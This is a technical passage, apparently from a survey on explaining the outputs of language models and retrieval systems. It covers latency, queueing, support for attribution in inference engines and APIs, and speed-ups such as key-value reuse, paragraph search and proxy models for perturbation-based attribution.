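Findings from studies of conversations with AI are less consistent. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), 31 of 54 participants preferred the virtual agents that responded after 1.5 seconds, and 33 disliked those that took 6.5 seconds. Longer delays also made the agents seem less competent and participants less willing to talk to them again.

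Tan and Yin (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, found almost the opposite for written tasks. Delaying the first token by 2, 9 or 20 seconds hardly changed how people used the system, but participants who waited only 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than did those who waited longer. Many took the delay as a sign that the AI was deliberating, although long waits sometimes frustrated them or made them doubt its reliability.

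*Worth the Wait?* (2026) helps separate the effect of a long wait from the effect of how an answer appears. Users gave no detectable extra credit to answers that took longer to write, and long waits made them less likely to ask another question. They also judged answers that appeared all at once more harshly than the same answers streamed on screen. A system that holds back a finished answer until the explanation is ready risks both fewer follow-up questions and harsher judgments, because it lengthens the wait and then shows the answer all at once.

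All these studies measured waits for a response. Users who already have an answer to read may be more patient about an explanation, but these results don't show whether they are.

### Scoring the original answer or generating new ones

The perturbation-based methods described so far keep the original answer and calculate its probability under each altered prompt. Other systems have the model write a new answer for each altered prompt and compare the texts. *RAG-Ex* (2024) introduced a widely cited method of this kind, which works with both open and proprietary models. Sudhi, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *Towards End-to-End Model-Agnostic Explanations for RAG Systems*, describe the procedure:

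1. Split the prompt into sentences.
2. Create altered prompts by leaving out one sentence at a time.
3. Have the model generate a response to each altered prompt.
4. Measure how similar each response is to the original one.
5. Normalize the similarities and reverse them, so that the sentence whose removal changes the response most gets the highest score.

Regenerating is slower because the model generates each new answer token by token, whereas a scoring pass processes all the tokens of an existing answer together. The table gives estimates for 40 altered prompts on one A100, with the 30-token answer and with a 300-token answer.

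| Procedure | 30-token answer (seconds) | 300-token answer (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring the original answer | 4.2 | 5.3 |
| Regenerating, one prompt after another | 13.7 | 100 |
| Regenerating, writing all 40 answers in one batch | 4.4 | 7.5 |

Batching the 40 altered prompts removes most of the difference, because the model then reads its weights once per step for all 40 answers. But the batch takes as long as its longest answer, and it uses memory that could serve other users. If the program instead sends the prompts to a hosted model in parallel, it has to wait for the slowest response. With 40 independent calls, there is an 87% chance that at least one is among the slowest 5%, so if those take most of a minute, the user will usually wait that long.

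Regenerating the answer through a paid interface also costs money. At the prices Hamilton and colleagues give for GPT-5.4 mini ($0.75 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens), the original costs about 0.09 cents and the 40 new ones about 3.5 cents.

Regenerating the answer requires only the model's text output and shows what the user would have read without a particular sentence. However, its scores are less precise. If removing a sentence lowers the probability of "Vienna" from 0.8 to 0.5, the model may still write "Vienna", which gives a score of zero. If the new answer differs only in naming Paris instead of Vienna, a general measure of text similarity may rate the two answers as almost the same. And if the model chooses tokens at random, its answers can vary even when the prompt doesn't.

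Scoring the original answer can be slow too. Randl and colleagues did this to explain how a language model used the retrieved documents. They timed five perturbation-based methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and ContextCite, on ten questions with ten documents each. Writing and explaining an answer took 27 to 32 seconds on average, depending on the method, and individual cases ranged from 18 to 45 seconds. Ten questions are too few to say which method is fastest, but every case exceeded the 10-second limit.

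### Fewer model calls with a knowledge graph

*KGRAG-Ex* (Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of model calls by altering a knowledge graph, which stores facts as named links between entities. It finds the shortest path between the entities in a question, turns the path into text for the model, and then removes one entity, link or group of connected elements at a time. For one medical question, the model first chose "an association", but switched to "a sequence" when the system removed "persistent pulmonary hypertension in the newborn" from the path.

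On multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, RAG-Ex averaged 65 model calls and 4,032 tokens, while KGRAG-Ex averaged 20 calls and 2,112 tokens. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from medical entrance exams, RAG-Ex used 61 calls and 3,661 tokens, and KGRAG-Ex used 19 calls and 2,180.5 tokens.

The number of calls fell by 69% on both datasets, but the number of tokens fell by only 48% and 40% because each call was longer. The waiting time probably falls by 69% only if the calls run one after another and each takes about the same time. Balanos and colleagues had RAG-Ex remove five tokens at a time, and removing whole sentences would require fewer calls. The comparison also excludes the work of building the graph, which required a language model to extract 133,287 links from medical texts.

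Repeating the retrieval for every altered input would take much longer. In *XGRAG*, Li, Bladinieres and colleagues (2026) estimate the computation needed for an explanation as the number of graph parts multiplied by the computation for one run of the retrieval system. They cite about 610,000 tokens per retrieval for GraphRAG, a well-known graph-based system, and fewer than 100 for LightRAG, which they chose instead. With 20 parts, an explanation would use about 12.2 million tokens with GraphRAG and fewer than 2,000 with LightRAG. A program that keeps the retrieved material can avoid this multiplication because it can remove a part without searching again.

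### How one explanation delays other users

Suppose a server handles one request at a time, in order of arrival. Requests arrive at random, one every 4 seconds on average, and each answer takes 2 seconds. The server is busy half the time, so some requests have to wait. The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives the mean time in the queue:

W = λ · E[S²] / (2 · (1 − ρ)),  where ρ = λ · E[S]

Here λ is the number of arrivals per second, S is the time the server spends on a request, E stands for the average, and ρ is the share of time the server is busy. With λ = 0.25 and S always equal to 2, the result is

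W = 0.25 · 4 / (2 · 0.5) = 1.0 second

Now suppose one request in ten also needs an 8-second explanation and so occupies the server for 10 seconds. The average service time rises to 2.8 seconds, ρ to 0.7 and E[S²] to 0.9 · 4 + 0.1 · 100 = 13.6. The mean queueing time becomes

W = 0.25 · 13.6 / (2 · 0.3) ≈ 5.7 seconds

Users who never asked for an explanation also wait 5.7 seconds, and then another 2 seconds for their answer. The additional work causes only part of the increase. If every request took 2.8 seconds, the total work would be the same but the mean wait would be 3.3 seconds. Uneven service times cause the rest, because several requests can queue behind one long explanation. The formula accounts for this by averaging the squares of the service times.

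The wait grows quickly as more people ask for explanations. If one request in five needs an explanation, the mean queueing time is 29 seconds. At one in four, the server has no spare capacity and the queue grows without limit. By contrast, adding a 0.2-second saliency computation to every request would raise the wait only from 1.0 to 1.3 seconds.

An engineer can reduce the delay by treating explanations as separate jobs. The table shows the mean waits in this example, assuming that separate requests for explanations also arrive at random. The last column gives the time until the explanation is complete, measured from the request for it or, if the explanation directly follows the answer, from the end of the answer.

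| Arrangement | Servers | Mean queueing time for an answer (seconds) | Mean time to an explanation (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation directly follows the answer | 1 | 5.7 | 8 |
| Answers go first, but explanations run without interruption | 1 | 2.6 | 17 |
| Answers go first, and explanations pause for them | 1 | 1.0 | 25 |
| Separate server for explanations | 2 | 1.0 | 9 |
| Two servers share one queue, and explanations directly follow answers | 2 | 0.3 | 8 |

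Perturbation-based methods are easy to pause because they consist of many separate passes. If an 8-second explanation consists of 40 passes of 0.2 seconds each, the server can check for new questions after every pass. This spares other users almost all of the delay without a second server, but the explanation takes three times as long.

Running explanations on a separate server keeps them from delaying answers, however many explanations people request. Sharing one queue between two servers lowers the average wait because either server can take the next request, but two long explanations running at once still block everyone.

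With batching, modern serving software can write several answers together and let a new request join after any token, so a request doesn't have to wait for another answer to finish. The formula for a server that handles one request at a time therefore overestimates the queueing time. Explanations still slow other users down, because a scoring pass takes much longer than writing one token. If the server runs one scoring pass for every token it writes, the 30-token answer in the running example takes about 3.5 seconds instead of 0.24. The user sees slow writing rather than a wait before the answer starts.

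### Explanations behind a button

*UKP-SQUARE v2* (Sachdeva, Puerto and colleagues, 2022) describes a public website where researchers could run and compare question-answering models. The site showed the answers first, followed by a button labelled "Explain this output". Clicking it produced a saliency map, which shades the input words according to their attribution scores. Users could compare the maps of up to three models.

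The platform offered three gradient-based methods (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad) and two attention-based methods, one that averaged the attention weights and one that multiplied them by their gradients. It did not use perturbation-based methods such as LIME to produce saliency maps. A second button, "Attack Method", started tests that ran models on inputs with words replaced or removed to see whether the answer changed. Some of these tests used saliency scores to choose the words.

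In one example, two models gave the same correct answer. One model's map highlighted "races", a relevant keyword, while the most important words for the other model had nothing to do with the answer. Sachdeva and colleagues concluded that the first model was right for the right reasons and that the second did not seem to understand the text properly. This conclusion relies on the maps being faithful, and their plausibility alone can't establish that.

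Integrated Gradients is much faster on the small models common on such platforms than in the running example. For a BERT model with 110 million parameters and a 400-token input, 50 steps take less than 0.1 seconds of computation on an A100 running at half its maximum speed. In the running example, a user who pressed the same button would wait more than 10 seconds. An interface that works well with one model may therefore need a different method or schedule after an upgrade to a larger one.

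### When to run the explanation

If users request explanations by clicking a button, the system computes only the explanations that somebody wants, and users can read the answer without waiting for its explanation. The system must save the exact prompt, the answer and the model version, because the documents may have changed by the time the user clicks. Otherwise the explanation might describe a different computation from the one that produced the answer. When a perturbation-based explanation takes several seconds, the system can show real progress, such as "17 of 40 sentences tested". With leave-one-out, it can also display each sentence's score as soon as it is ready, whereas LIME and ContextCite have to collect their results before fitting the surrogate model.

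The system can also start the explanation automatically as soon as the answer is on the screen. A 30-token answer has about 22 words, which take five or six seconds to read at 240 words per minute. Leave-one-out would finish in 4.2 seconds, so many users would not notice a wait. However, the system would also compute explanations that nobody opens. In the queue example, an 8-second explanation for every request would need two and a half times the server's capacity. Automatic explanations therefore suit fast methods or systems with spare hardware.

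For questions that many people ask in the same form, the system can compute the answer and explanation in advance and store both. The wait then almost disappears, even with a slow method. But a stored explanation is valid only for the same prompt, answer and model, so the system has to compute the explanation again if a document changes or the search component returns different sentences. Stored answers also appear instantly, which could make users judge them more harshly. *Worth the Wait?* proposes testing whether showing them at a readable pace prevents this.

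Explaining a random sample of requests may be enough to monitor the system. A service with 10,000 requests a day could explain 100 of them overnight, which would take about 13 minutes at 8 seconds each. Randl and colleagues used samples of 100 or 200 questions per dataset to study how language models use retrieved documents. In some of their setups, more than 70% of questions showed a mismatch within the top three documents, meaning the model either ignored the top-ranked document or relied mainly on one that the search component considered less relevant. An operator could detect a problem this common from a sample, without making any user wait.

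Small samples are much less useful for finding rare faults. If a fault affects one request in 1,000, a sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of containing a case. Sampling also does not help a user who wants to check a particular answer, so an operator may still need to offer explanations on demand.

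## What each method requires of the software pipeline

The scheduling choices above assume that the system can compute the explanation. Madsen and colleagues order methods by how much access they need. Some only evaluate the model, others also need a dataset, gradients or the embedding matrix, and the most demanding need every weight and operation. In production, the software matters as much as the access, because a company can own a model's weights but run them in a program that doesn't compute gradients.

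### What a gradient-based method needs

A gradient-based method has three requirements:

- the model's weights
- a differentiable path from the input embeddings to the target score
- software that records the forward pass and can run a backward pass through it

If the answer already exists, the scoring pass gives a differentiable path from the embeddings to the target score F. Choosing a token is a discrete step with no useful derivative, but the scoring pass doesn't include that step because the answer tokens are fixed before it starts.

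Software is usually the obstacle to computing gradients. Most production systems run an inference engine, a program built for fast forward passes for many users. As of 2026, vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source engines, document dozens of request options, none of which returns gradients. SGLang accepts embeddings in place of text, which allows a rough substitute. If an engineer shrinks all the embeddings of one sentence by 1%, the resulting drop in F divided by 0.01 approximates the sentence's gradient-times-input score. But scoring 40 sentences this way takes 41 forward passes, as many as leave-one-out, and 16-bit rounding can distort such small differences.

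Compressing a model's weights saves memory but can make gradients harder to compute. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 reduces an 8-billion-parameter model from 16 GB to about 4 GB. The backward pass multiplies by the same weights as the forward pass, so it also needs a routine that decompresses them, but fast routines for compressed weights often support only the forward pass. Rounding the activations as well adds a step whose derivative is zero almost everywhere. The common fix is to ignore the rounding during the backward pass, which makes the gradient an approximation.

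Efficient attention code mainly affects methods that read attention weights. FlashAttention can run a backward pass but doesn't store attention weights, so AT2, the attention-based method timed earlier, recalculates the weights it needs from the hidden states (the lists of numbers between layers). The speed advantage that Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured holds even with this extra step. AT2 needs only the attention weights of the 30 answer tokens, which take up about 65 MB in the running example, compared with 2.3 GB for the full matrix. Layer-wise relevance propagation is harder to combine with FlashAttention because its rules change how derivatives pass through individual steps of the attention calculation, which FlashAttention merges into one.

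According to NVIDIA's page *Additional Outputs*, the company's TensorRT LLM engine has an option to return hidden states or attention weights, but it works only if the model's code supplies them.

An engineer who wants gradients therefore usually has to load a second copy of the model in software such as PyTorch. By the earlier estimates, this takes nearly 22 GB of memory in the running example. If the copy is uncompressed while the engine serves a compressed version, the explanation describes a slightly different model from the one users query. The engineer can check for a mismatch by computing the log-probability of the answer in both. If the engine gives −6.7 and the copy −9, the copy's gradients are a poor guide to what the served model did.

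### Scoring an existing answer in an inference engine

Perturbation-based methods work much better with inference engines, because an engine only has to return the probability of an answer supplied in the input. All three engines can do this. The program appends the answer to the altered prompt, sends both as input and requests the log-probabilities of the input tokens.

In vLLM, the option is called `prompt_logprobs`. vLLM always generates at least one new token, which the program can discard. By default, these requests don't reuse stored results from earlier prompts with the same beginning, because vLLM returns no log-probabilities for reused tokens. To allow reuse, the engineer sets `skip_reading_prefix_cache` to false and uses `prompt_logprob_start` to mark where scoring begins. In the running example, the unaltered prompt occupies positions 0 to 1,019 and the answer starts at 1,020.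 The correct value for `prompt_logprob_start` is 1,019, because each position predicts the next token.

SGLang returns log-probabilities only for newly generated tokens unless the request sets `logprob_start_len`, so a request that omits it gets no score for the answer. It also lists a separate scoring endpoint.

TensorRT LLM returns the N most probable tokens at each input position. Removing an important sentence can make the token being scored so improbable that it drops off this list, so an engineer should check that the token is always included. If it isn't, TensorRT LLM can return the complete logits, which are about 128,000 numbers per position for a model like Llama 3.

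Sending token IDs is safer than sending text, because a tokenizer may merge the last character of the prompt with the first of the answer, and the program would then score different tokens from those the model wrote. The engineer also needs to know which probabilities the inference engine reports. According to a reply in the vLLM forum thread *Given a completion text for a fixed prompt text, how to calculate*, vLLM calculates them before applying the temperature, the setting that makes token choice more or less random. The scores then reflect the model's own distribution, even if the system samples from a sharper or flatter one.

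Identical requests can also give slightly different results. According to SGLang, logits may vary with the other requests in the batch and with the reuse of stored results, unless the operator turns on deterministic inference. Scoring the unaltered prompt several times measures this variation. If the results differ by 0.02, a sentence with a score of 0.01 has no measurable effect.

### Models behind a hosted interface

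OpenAI's hosted models allow much less. The chat interface returns log-probabilities only for output tokens, with up to 20 alternatives at each position, according to the 2026 reference *Create chat completion*. A program can include an existing answer in the conversation but can't get that answer's probability. Older code may rely on the separate completions endpoint, which could return log-probabilities for the prompt. OpenAI's *Completions* lists three models for that endpoint, and *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026* lists September 28, 2026 as the shutdown date for all three.

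The 20 alternatives are enough for some short answers. Suppose the model has to reply with a city name, and "Vienna" has a probability of 0.8 as the first token. Removing one sentence from the input may push "Vienna" out of the 20 tokens listed. Any missing token is at most as probable as the last one listed, so if that one has a probability of 0.002, the log-probability of "Vienna" has fallen by about 6.0 or more. This works only for the first token, because the probabilities at later positions depend on the tokens the model has already written.

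Another option is to sample up to 128 answers in one request and estimate the probability of "Vienna" from the share of answers that name it. If the true value is 0.8, the standard error with 128 answers is about 0.035. At the GPT-5.4 mini prices used earlier, 40 altered prompts would cost about 72 cents with 128 answers each, compared with 3.5 cents with one answer each.

Log-probabilities may also be unavailable, because some models, particularly newer reasoning models, may not support every option in the interface. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that a request for 20 alternatives per token worked on GPT-5.4 but failed on GPT-5.4 mini, without a useful error message. OpenAI has also deprecated the seed option and does not guarantee that repeated requests give the same result. Without log-probabilities, regenerating the answer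 and comparing the texts is often the only direct method left. The alternative is to explain an open model in place of the closed one, but the two may behave differently.

### What a perturbation-based method needs

Perturbation requires less access to the model but more code around it:

- a splitter that divides the context into units
- a rule for removing a unit
- a sampler, if the method alters random combinations
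- a scheduler that sends the altered prompts and collects the results
- a comparison function, such as a difference in log-probability or a measure of text similarity
- a regression for LIME, Kernel SHAP and ContextCite
- in some methods, an auxiliary model
- a record of the random seeds and of what each altered prompt left out

The sentence splitter is easy to get wrong, because simple rules break sentences at "Dr." or treat a whole table as one sentence. Rejoining all the pieces should reproduce the original prompt exactly, including its token IDs. If a line break is lost, every altered prompt differs from the original by that line break as well as by the intended change.

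The inference engine can limit how a method removes text. Deleting text works in every engine, but blocking attention to a sentence requires control over the attention mask, which vLLM and SGLang don't offer in their request options. Blocking attention is possible in PyTorch, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues did it to train AT2.

The scheduler has to handle failures as well as send requests. If one of 40 leave-one-out calls times out, there is no score for the sentence omitted in that call, and the scheduler must repeat it. A regression can leave out the failed prompt, provided failures are unrelated to the content. If long prompts time out more often than short ones, leaving out the failed prompts biases the sample.

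Auxiliary models need different amounts of preparation. ReAGent can use RoBERTa as it is, whereas AT2 has to learn its coefficients for each language model it explains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained it on 2,000 examples with 32 altered inputs each, which takes 64,000 forward passes. At 0.11 seconds per full scoring pass, that is about two hours on one A100. Training on a general set of instructions worked about as well as training on examples from the task, so a system without stored questions can still use AT2.

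### Systems with several stages

Even with full access to the weights, gradients can't explain a whole retrieval system. The search component ranks documents and passes on the best ones. Suppose it passes on only one, and document A scores 0.82 while document B scores 0.80. A tiny change to the question leaves A in first place, so the answer's derivative through this choice is zero. When B overtakes A, the answer jumps. Tool calls interrupt the gradient path similarly, because the model writes a command as text, a separate program runs it, and the result returns as new text.

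Perturbation only compares a component's inputs with its outputs, so it does not need a continuous path. Sudhi and colleagues therefore also apply their language-model procedure to the search component, which they explain separately. They leave out one word of a retrieved document at a time, recompute the document's embedding and measure how far its similarity to the question falls. In the running example, explaining why the search found one 25-token sentence would take about 19 runs of the embedding model and none of the much larger language model.

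Sudhi and colleagues compared their explanations with features that users had marked as important. The explanations of the search component were 64.7% complete, and those of the language model had an F1 score (which combines precision and completeness) of 76.9%. These figures measure plausibility, since the users marked what they believed mattered. Users rated the explanations of the language model lower than those of a method with access to the model's internals (3.42 against 3.98 for completeness, and 3.45 against 4.04 for correctness). Sudhi and colleagues still recommend their approach because it works with any model, but they concede that scoring single words ignores how embedding models are trained.

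Explaining the search and the model separately can miss effects that pass through both. Suppose a question asks where two states signed a treaty in 1815. If the program removes "1815" but keeps the retrieved documents, the model may still answer "Vienna", so the year seems unimportant. If the program also repeats the search, it may find documents about a different treaty, making the probability of "Vienna" fall sharply. The difference between the two results is the part of the year's influence that passes through the search. Measuring this part for every word of a 20-token question takes about 15 extra runs of the full system.

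Repeating a tool call is riskier than repeating a search, because the tool may send a message, make a payment or return different data later. The program should save each tool's output and reuse it, unless the purpose is to explain the call itself.

A model's written reasoning is also an intermediate stage. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, an open reasoning model, by treating parts of its reasoning as units alongside the context. A document that the model has already paraphrased in its reasoning may then score near zero because the model can use the paraphrase instead, just as it can work out an age from a birth year already in the answer without using the source. This kind of explanation may be impossible with hosted models, as OpenAI offers developers an encrypted version of the reasoning tokens.

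### Merging and displaying the scores

Gradient-based methods score tokens, so the program has to combine these scores to show users one score per word. The tokenizer can provide the character positions of each token, which the program uses to group tokens into words. If a word consists of three tokens with scores of 0.2, 0.5 and −0.1, the sum is 0.6, the mean 0.2 and the maximum 0.5. The sum suits Integrated Gradients and gradient times input because it leaves the total score across the text unchanged. With gradient norms, summing favours words that the tokenizer splits into many pieces.

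Adding up leave-one-out token scores can be misleading. If "Vienna" is split into two tokens, removing either one might make the name unrecognizable and lower F by 4. The two scores then add up to 8, but removing the whole word may lower F by only 4. Perturbation-based methods should therefore use whole words or sentences as units from the start.

Colours can also mislead, because many displays give the darkest shade to the highest score in each explanation. A sentence that scores 0.05 in one answer can then look as important as one that scores 4.4 in another. Using a fixed scale or showing the score next to the sentence prevents this.

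In some languages, the word labels on a plot may be unreadable. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (Zia and Malik, 2026) examined SHAP and LIME plots in four languages written from right to left. The scores were correct, but the plotting library Matplotlib drew the letters in the wrong order and, in Arabic script, failed to join them. Zia and Malik rendered 200 words per language, read them back with text-recognition software and counted the errors. An error rate of 0 means the software read every word correctly, and a rate near 1 means the label no longer conveys the word. The table also covers a common workaround, which reshapes and reorders the letters before plotting.

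| Language | Matplotlib 3.10.8, default | Matplotlib 3.10.8, workaround | Matplotlib 3.11.0, default | Matplotlib 3.11.0, workaround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.839 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.815 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.131 | 0.147 | 0.838 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.344 | 0.981 |

Version 3.11.0, released in June 2026, draws the labels in all four languages much better by default. But it also reorders text that the workaround has already reordered, so programs that use the workaround produce unreadable plots without any error message. The workaround never helped with Urdu, because the font lacks the characters that the workaround substitutes. The remaining errors for Urdu and Hebrew come mostly from the text-recognition software.

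Zia and Malik offer a package that draws the labels correctly under both versions, but as images, which screen readers can't read. They have not yet tested whether native speakers understand the plots better. Their method requires whole words, because a fragment of an Arabic-script word has no valid form on its own. For these languages, a program therefore has to merge token scores into word scores before drawing the plot.

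Some tools also use a language model to describe the scores in sentences. Zia and Malik instruct the model not to add or reorder features, but they have not tested whether it complies, and they warn that fluent text may seem authoritative even when the scores are wrong. If another company hosts the language model, this step also sends the user's text to that company.

### Libraries

Existing libraries cover parts of this work. Dhaini and colleagues compared several in May 2025 when they introduced their own, EvalxNLP. Captum, a general library for PyTorch models, had the most attribution methods, 22, but only two measures for evaluating them. Inseq, which handles models that generate text, had no built-in evaluation. The library ferret, which specializes in text, offered five methods and six measures.

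EvalxNLP includes eight explanation methods and nine measures of faithfulness, plausibility and complexity. It takes its gradient-based methods from Captum and uses the original implementation of LIME. It supports only classification, so it can't explain the answer in the running example. Inseq is the closest fit of the four, but the engineer would have to add the evaluation. Sudhi and colleagues have also published code written for retrieval systems, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues have published code written for AT2.

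### Requirements by method

In the table, "engine" means an inference engine that can score supplied text, and "chat interface" means OpenAI's. Gradient-based and attention-based methods also need a step that merges token scores.

| Method | Access to the model | Engine | Chat interface | Additional components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency, gradient times input | weights, backward pass | no | no | none |
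| Integrated Gradients | weights, backward pass | no | no | reference input, check of the sum |
| SmoothGrad | weights, backward pass | no | no | noise level, seed |
| DeepLIFT | weights, modified backward pass | no | no | reference input, rules for each type of layer |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | weights, modified backward pass | no | no | rules for each type of layer |
| Averaged attention weights | attention weights | if it returns them | no | none |
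| AT2 | attention weights, or hidden states and weights | if it returns attention weights | no | coefficients learned for each model |
| Leave-one-out, original answer | log-probabilities of a supplied answer | yes | no | splitter, removal rule, scheduler |
| LIME, Kernel SHAP, ContextCite, original answer | log-probabilities of a supplied answer | yes | no | splitter, removal rule, scheduler, sampler, seed, regression |
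| Leave-one-out, new answers | text output | yes | yes | splitter, removal rule, scheduler, text comparison |

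## How to make perturbation-based explanations faster

Leave-one-out on the 40 sentences of the running example takes 39 scoring passes. Much of that work is repeated because each altered prompt differs from the original by only one sentence. Software can avoid part of this repetition without changing the scores. Approximations save more by testing fewer removals, running them on a smaller model, or replacing them with a trained predictor.

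### Reusing stored keys and values

In Llama and similar models, the keys and values at each position depend only on the text up to that position, so removing sentence 30 doesn't change what the model computed for sentences 1 to 29. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel), a collection of speed-ups for leave-one-out, stores the keys and values of the original prompt and restarts the computation where the removed sentence began. The model then processes half of the context on average, which halves the number of operations.

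In the running example, the total drops from 39 scoring passes to about 20 if the question comes after the documents. In practice, Liu and colleagues measured a speed-up of 1.6 times instead of 2. They recommend always using this technique because the scores stay the same apart from small rounding differences.

Reusing cached keys and values helps ContextCite much less. ContextCite removes half of the sentences at random, so on average only one sentence comes before the first removal. The remaining sentences after that point need new keys and values because the text before them has changed.

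### Testing paragraphs before sentences

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel also reduce the number of removals by searching in two stages. They first score each paragraph by removing it, and keep the paragraphs with the highest scores. They then join these into a shorter context and remove its sentences one at a time.

Suppose the 40 sentences form eight paragraphs of five. Testing the paragraphs takes the equivalent of 7 scoring passes. If the program keeps the best two, the shortened prompt has 300 tokens, including the question and answer, and testing its ten sentences takes the equivalent of another 3 passes. The total is 10 passes, about a quarter of the original computation.

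The search relies on a paragraph's score being close to the sum of its sentences' scores. For Llama 3.1 70B on HotpotQA, the correlation between the two was 0.97. Redundant evidence is an exception, because if two paragraphs state the answer, the first stage may discard both. Liu and colleagues therefore advise removing duplicate text before running any form of leave-one-out. They suggest keeping three to five paragraphs for questions that depend on a small part of the context.

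The final scores also apply to the shortened context, which can differ from what the model originally read. For example, a sentence that settles a contradiction between two documents may seem unimportant once one of those documents has been removed.

Perturbation methods can also test fewer removals by using earlier results to choose the next one. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan et al., 2025) treats this as a bandit problem, where the aim is to find the best options while testing the others as little as possible. Its method needed up to 30% fewer model queries than existing methods and produced explanations that were at least as good.

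However, choosing queries adaptively makes them harder to run in parallel. Using 30% fewer queries would reduce ContextCite's 32 altered prompts to about 22. On four GPUs, the 32 prompts take about 0.5 seconds because they can run at the same time, while 22 run one after another take about 1.2 seconds.

### Running the removals on a smaller model

A proxy model is a smaller model that scores the full model's answer. It doesn't have to be able to write that answer, as long as removing text affects its scores in a similar way. On HotpotQA, Liu and colleagues compared the sentence scores of Llama 3.1 70B with those of smaller Llama models. The correlation was 0.94 for the 8-billion-parameter model, which needs about a ninth of the computation, and 0.88 for the 1-billion-parameter model, which needs about a seventieth. Models from other families, such as Mistral 7B, also worked as proxies, but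 somewhat less well.

A proxy can give misleading scores when it and the full model have learned different facts. For example, the full model may have learned in training that a treaty was signed in Vienna, so removing the sentence that names the city barely changes its answer. A small proxy that hasn't learned this fact depends on the sentence, which therefore gets a high score. The explanation then wrongly attributes the full model's answer to the document instead of to its training.

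A more cautious version uses the proxy only to discard low-scoring sentences and tests the rest on the full model. The ten sentences that Llama 8B scored highest included 85% of the sentences that stood out in the 70B model's own scores, so the other 15% were discarded before the full model could test them.

The table gives estimates for the running example, with an 8B model and a 1B proxy. The program reuses stored keys and values in every row except the first and third.

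| Procedure | Scoring passes of the 8B model | Estimated seconds on an A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 39 | 4.2 |
| Leave-one-out, reusing keys and values | 20 | 2.2 |
| Paragraph search, no reuse | 10 | 1.1 |
| Paragraph search | 5.5 | 0.6 |
| Proxy selects ten sentences, 8B model tests them | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| Proxy tests all sentences | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| Paragraph search on the proxy | 0.7 | 0.1 |

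Combining all three techniques reduces the computation by a factor of about 56 here. A small proxy saves much more with a 70B model, for which Liu and colleagues measured a speed-up of more than 300 times. Explaining an answer then took about a thirtieth as long as generating it. Their HotpotQA prompts averaged 41 sentences and about 1,250 tokens, close to the size of the running example.

They judged a fast method's faithfulness by whether its top-ranked sentences were the ones that stood out under exact leave-one-out on the full model. Faithfulness declined as they used smaller proxies or kept fewer paragraphs. They also compared the rankings with sentences that human annotators had marked as important. At 300 times the speed of exact leave-one-out, agreement with the annotators was only 10% lower, but agreement with the full model's scores fell more. A small proxy may therefore still find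 sentences that look relevant but miss some of what is specific to the full model.

With the same amount of compute, the combined techniques generally beat gradient norms, attention weights and ContextCite. But the methods were scored on how well they matched leave-one-out, so the scores didn't reward ContextCite for detecting redundant evidence that leave-one-out misses. With Qwen 2.5 72B as the full model, plain attention weights were also competitive.

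### Explaining a closed model with an open one

A proxy is especially useful when the full model's interface doesn't return the probability of an existing answer. *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) queries the closed model once, to get its answer. A local open model then scores that answer under each altered prompt, and a weighted linear fit produces the attribution scores, as in LIME. The fit weights each altered prompt according to how far it is from the original, measured by comparing the open model's internal representations of the two texts.

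They compared RoPE-LIME with gSMILE, a version of LIME that has the closed model write new text for every altered prompt. They marked the five most influential words by hand in each of 50 questions from the MMLU benchmark, and ran both methods with 60 altered inputs per question. RoPE-LIME with Qwen-8B had an F1 score of 0.51, and gSMILE with GPT-4o mini had 0.37. On a measure of ranking quality where random scores average 0.5, RoPE-LIME reached 0.56 and gSMILE 0.43, so neither agreed closely with the human labels.

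The labels record which words people considered influential, so these results measure plausibility and don't show that Qwen-8B responds to removals as GPT-4o mini does. The two models also come from different families, and in the *AttriBoT* experiments, proxies from a different family were less reliable.

Picov and Goru remove several sentences at once and limit the number of altered prompts to c · log K, where c and K depend on the number of sentences. On HotpotQA examples with 9 to 11 sentences, this reached an F1 score of 0.46, compared with 0.27 for leave-one-out. The comparison somewhat favors their method, because they chose the best settings on the same examples. In those settings, c equals the number of sentences for all but the shortest contexts, so the number of altered prompts grows slightly faster than the number of sentences, although they describe the growth as logarithmic.

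### Long documents and regenerated answers

Some methods have the model generate a new answer for every altered input, which is extremely slow with long documents. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) estimated Shapley values for answers based on ten documents, using two models from the T5 family. With 100 random orderings, a standard calculation took 12 to 20 hours per answer on one A100 GPU.

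They reduced this to about an hour or less with two techniques. One is a search like the paragraph search above, but with three levels. It scores documents, then the sentences of important documents, then the words of important sentences. The other is a form of speculative decoding, which saves the answers the model has already generated and checks them against each new altered input. A single run of the decoder (the part of a T5 model that generates the answer) shows whether the model would still produce the same words. The program generates a new answer only if it wouldn't, and adds that answer to the saved ones.

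In the running example, regenerating 40 answers one after another takes 13.7 seconds. Suppose 35 of the altered prompts still lead to the original answer. Checking all 40 takes 4.2 seconds and generating the five new answers takes 1.2, for a total of 5.4 seconds. Checking first gives exactly the same answers as ordinary generation when the model always picks the most probable token, as it did in these experiments.

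Using 10 random orders instead of 100 cut the time for the larger model to about five minutes, compared with two hours for the standard calculation. Another technique cut the time to compute document-level scores from several minutes to less than ten seconds, but it works only for a model that encodes each passage separately. The program encodes the passages once and changes only which ones the decoder can access. This doesn't work for Llama, because its representation of a passage depends on everything before it.

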